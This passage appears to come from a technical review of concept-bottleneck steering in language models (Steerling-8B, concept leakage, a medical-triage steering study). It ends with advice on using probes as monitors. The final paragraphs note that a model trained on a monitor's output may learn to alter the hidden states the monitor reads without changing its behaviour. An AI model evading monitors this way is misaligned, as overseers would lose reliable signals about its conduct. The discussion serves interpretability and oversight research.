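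### A side branch and a bottleneck

Because the head is a side branch, overwriting its output doesn't steer the model. To steer through the head, a researcher has to edit the hidden state until the head's output changes. Suppose a linear head reads positive sentiment from the last hidden state with weights w. The smallest edit that raises its score by δ is

h′ = h + δw/‖w‖².

If the output layer reads h directly, this edit changes the gap between the model's scores for "good" and "bad" by

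δ(E_good − E_bad) · w/‖w‖²,

where E_good and E_bad are the two words' output vectors. The change is zero if w is perpendicular to the difference between them, and nothing in the head's loss rules this out.

The head is also useless for checking whether such an edit worked, because its score rises by exactly δ even if the text stays the same.

In a concept bottleneck, a concept c with value k_c and vector K_c contributes k_c(K_c · E_y) to the score of token y. Raising the value by δ therefore changes the score by δ(K_c · E_y), which a researcher can calculate before making the edit.

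In Steerling-8B, this calculation holds only if the software keeps the original remainder, the part of the hidden state that the concepts don't explain, when someone edits a concept. If it recomputes the remainder after the edit, the new remainder cancels the edit exactly.

### Steering Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B further upstream, before the bottleneck. At each position where the model has yet to fill in a token, they add the concept's vector to the hidden state in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

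h ← h + γK_c/‖K_c‖.

They choose γ for each concept so that the added vector's largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept. To suppress a concept, they make γ negative and also lower the scores of the words that the concept promotes. They leave other words alone because subtracting the concept's whole effect would raise the scores of words that point the opposite way. For "academic and commercial publishing", that would have promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

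Researchers also steer ordinary language models by adding vectors, but they have to estimate those vectors from examples, whereas Steerling-8B's concept vectors are weights the model already uses to make predictions. Steering was still unreliable at the end of the main training run. About a third of the tested concepts stayed inactive in the bottleneck no matter how strongly Madsen and colleagues added the corresponding vectors. They concluded that the model had not learned to respond to such additions because its training had never included them.

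The next stage of training therefore included four short steering phases. Each was one pass through about 400 million tokens, with concept labels on individual tokens instead of whole chunks. During these phases, training added a concept's vector at the tokens labelled with that concept, as steering does. One loss rewarded a high value for the concept in the bottleneck. Another rewarded giving probability to words unusually common in text about the concept. The ordinary language-modelling loss remained to keep the text coherent.

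To evaluate steering, Madsen and colleagues generated 128-token passages for 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for writing quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
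| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Short extra training without steering phases, steered | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Short extra training with steering phases, steered | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Full extra training with steering phases, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly brings the requested concept into the text. The steering phases mainly improved the writing and had little effect on how strongly the concept appeared, since the concept score had already risen from 1.07 to 1.21 with extra training alone.

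The evidence that steering works better than prompting is weak. Steering the fully trained model gave about the same combined score as prompting its less capable predecessor, and Madsen and colleagues don't report how well prompting works on the fully trained model. They also don't compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of similar quality steered by estimated vectors, which would show whether building the concepts in makes them easier to control.

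### When a concept carries more than its name

Steering by name works as intended only if a concept's value means what its name suggests. In concept leakage, the value also carries other information. Suppose a bottleneck contains the concept "positive" and the model must predict either "good" or "great". It could set the concept to 0.91 before "good" and 0.95 before "great". The concept loss is similar for both values (0.09 and 0.05 nats), but an output layer with large weights can use the difference to pick the word. Someone who raised the value to make the text more positive would then also unknowingly affect which of the two words the model picks.

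Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The bottleneck's arithmetic would still be exact, and changing the concept's value would have the predicted effect on every score, but the name would describe only part of what had changed. One could detect this by checking whether the concept's value predicts the gender of the people in texts that are all about sports.

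Leakage arises because any useful information in the concept values can lower the language-modelling loss. Feeding the true labels to the output layer during training prevents this, since a label of 0 or 1 can't carry extra information. In a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues compared using the true labels at least half the time with phasing them out completely. General ability was unaffected, but the rating of how well each concept's promoted words match its name reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the labels were kept and stalled near 2.6 when they were phased out. This is indirect evidence about leakage, because the rating concerns the concepts' vectors and not their values.

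Setting a labelled concept such as "sports" to zero can also fail to remove the information if the unlabelled concepts contain a copy of it. Steerling-8B's loss for overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the model was trained further to follow instructions, so edits to labelled concepts may be less complete in that version.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tackled this problem by reserving space for a concept in advance. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on colours. Each colour had to pass through four or five numbers, scaled to form a vector z of length 1. For examples labelled "red", they added the loss

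1 − z · v,

where v is a direction fixed before training. This acts like a reconstruction head whose weights never change. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough.

Removing the component along v during use raised the squared error for red from 0 to 0.28 and left six other colours intact. Reconstructing red as medium grey would give an error of 0.25, so the output retained little of the red. But deleting the weights attached to that dimension also ruined the reconstruction of cyan, probably because the model had come to use the same dimension for cyan, red's opposite on the colour wheel. In a second design, Fraser and Wielopolski pushed all colours away from the dimension while still attracting red to it. Deleting its weights then raised the error for red by 0.34 and had no visible effect on the other six colours.

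These figures are for the most selective of the best models among 60 training runs, and the networks are tiny. All their information must pass through the four or five numbers, whereas a language model could keep a copy of the same information elsewhere in its thousands of dimensions. Still, as the cyan result illustrates, giving a concept its own direction doesn't stop a network from encoding other information along that direction too.

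A concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder applies a similar idea to an existing language model by reserving some of the autoencoder's learned directions for named, supervised concepts. These concepts can be used to control the model only if the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original hidden state. Any information lost in the reconstruction then harms the model's predictions, but adding it back lets information bypass the concepts.

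### Correcting missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering could correct models' errors in medical triage. They used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The models wrote free-text advice, and a program searched it for phrases that recommend urgent action.

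By this measure, Steerling-8B detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, detected 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's hidden states distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, and they tried four ways to close it.

One method set the values of 20 hazard-related concepts directly in Steerling-8B. Another used a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 14 of Qwen to fix 20 hazard-related directions at their average level in detected hazards. The other two methods added a direction to Qwen's hidden states, activation patching at layer 22 and a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23.

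| Model and edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder, hazard directions | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
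| Qwen, sparse autoencoder, random directions | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
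| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the physician-written cases. Basu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods corrects more than a minority of errors, and that steering the concepts did no better than changing random ones. The second conclusion is right, but the experiment provides little evidence about concept bottlenecks in general.

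Steerling-8B barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases before steering. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so there was little correct behaviour for steering to strengthen. Almost all of its concept values (99.92%) were below 0.01, so setting 20 random concepts to zero should usually change almost nothing, but it reversed the result in 55 of 132 cases. The most likely explanation is that the model's answers vary from run to run. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers at random, and they specify deterministic generation only for the last two methods. If every case had the same 36% chance of an alarm on each run, rerunning the model would "correct" 36% of the missed hazards and "lose" 64% of the detected ones. The random edits produced 31% and 62%. A second run without any edit would have measured this variation directly.

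The version of Steerling-8B may matter too. Basu and colleagues published their study in March 2026, five months before Madsen and colleagues described the steering phases. Basu and colleagues list version 0.1.2 of the Steerling software and cite the announcement of the base model, but don't say whether their copy of the model had been through those phases. They also overrode concept values in the bottleneck, whereas Madsen and colleagues trained the model to respond to vectors added in earlier layers. Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, although the concept library covers general text.

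Steering with the sparse autoencoder changed no answers, which looks more like a software fault than a real result. The method replaces Qwen's hidden states with imperfect reconstructions, so it should change at least a few answers even without steering. Adding a random direction of strength 1 at a later layer changed 14 answers. It seems more likely that the edit never reached the model than that later layers compensated for it, which is the explanation Basu and colleagues suggest.

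The two remaining methods are the same except that they use adjacent layers. Both take the average hidden state of detected hazards, subtract that of missed ones, and scale the result to length 1. At strength 5, they had net gains of 11 and 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. This is reasonable evidence that the direction matters, although there was no random control at strength 10, where the gain was largest.

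The gain may still overstate the benefit. Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same 144 cases that they then tried to correct. They also don't report how the direction affected the harmless cases. A direction that made Qwen recommend urgent care more often for everyone would correct many missed hazards but also cause many false alarms.

### How large was the gap?

Much of the reported gap comes from the program that classified the answers. It searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", but Qwen was prompted to advise a care coordinator, so it often referred to the patient in the third person. The program counted advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider", for example, as a miss. A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% (65 hazards) to 73% (105). The phrase list also fit some hazards badly. Of the 132 hazards the physician wrote, 37 concerned privacy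 or taking medicines as prescribed, for which urgent care isn't always the right advice.

Qwen had therefore flagged at least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards in different words. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the steering results, because the same program judged the answers with and without steering. But they also used the program's classifications to compute the steering direction, so that direction may partly separate "call your doctor" from "contact the patient's provider", and some corrections may be only changes in wording.

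The gap of 53 percentage points also comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different measure. A detection rate depends on how readily a model flags a case, and an AUROC doesn't. Accuracy is a more direct comparison, with the probe classifying 96% of cases correctly at its best layer and Qwen's answers under the original program classifying 70% correctly. The probe still had an advantage, because it was trained on hundreds of labelled cases like those in the test.

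The probe could also have exploited the source of the cases. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that recognised the physician's cases and called them all hazardous would detect 92% of hazards, with false alarms on 27% of harmless cases. Its AUROC would be

(1 + 0.917 − 0.266)/2 = 0.83,

without any medical knowledge. Telling an invented case from a real patient's message is probably easy. The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the lowest layer, which suggests that the choice of words was enough for most of its performance.

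Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's AUROC for each source, but the overall figure limits how low each could be, assuming that it pools all the held-out predictions. Pairing each of the 144 hazards with each of the 256 harmless cases gives 36,864 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 680 of them wrongly. If all the errors were among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written cases, the AUROC for those cases would still be 0.92, so the source can't fully explain the result. But the real messages include only 12 hazards and make up 2,256 pairs. If all the errors were there, the AUROC for real messages would be 0.70. The overall result is therefore compatible with mediocre performance on real messages, which are what a working system would receive.

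### Reading without steering

Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a monitor that flags doubtful cases for a person to review. This avoids the main difficulty of steering, because a monitor only has to predict correctly on new cases, even if the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads. A probe that recognises hazards from the topic of a message would therefore be acceptable, as long as the topic remains a good guide. But every message in a clinic comes from a patient, so a probe that relies on the source would be unsuitable there.

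A probe for hazards will flag many cases that the model has already handled correctly. To find the model's mistakes, the monitor should send a case for review only when the probe indicates a hazard and the model's answer recommends no action. Its score should be the share of the model's missed hazards that it catches, not the share of all hazards.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still give reviewers many false alarms to check, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common hazards are. Hazards made up 6% of the real messages in the triage study. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 10% of harmless messages. In 1,000 messages, it would correctly flag 54 of the 60 hazards and wrongly flag 94 of the 940 harmless messages, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. By the original count, Qwen's own answers did worse, flagging 21 of the 200 real messages, only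 3 of which contained a hazard.

Validation should therefore use messages from the place where the monitor will work, with the threshold fixed beforehand. An informative first test of the triage probe would be to train it on the physician's cases and test it on the real messages, but twelve hazards are too few for a precise result. Even if the probe found 11 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 65% to 99%. Estimating a 90% detection rate to within five percentage points would take about 140 real hazards, or about 2,300 messages if 6% contain one.

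The monitor should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the text, such as a classifier based on word counts or a second language model. If the baseline does equally well, the hidden states add no information about hazards, although a probe may still be worth using because it requires almost no extra computation when run alongside the model. Hidden states are more likely to add information when the target concerns the model itself, such as whether its answer is a guess.

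Reconstruction heads and concept bottlenecks could also serve as monitors, with the advantage of covering many named features at once, but their training creates risks that a probe on a frozen model doesn't have. If a user requested positive text by setting semantic fusion's input features, the head could copy those features and indicate positive sentiment even when the model wrote something negative. The steering phases of Steerling-8B's training taught it to raise a concept's value whenever someone adds the matching vector, so a high value during steering doesn't confirm that the concept appears in the text. In both cases, a monitor of the finished text would be a better check.

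Later training can change a model's hidden states, so a monitor that worked on one version needs to be tested again on the next. Training a model on a monitor's output can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to change the hidden states the monitor uses without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect.
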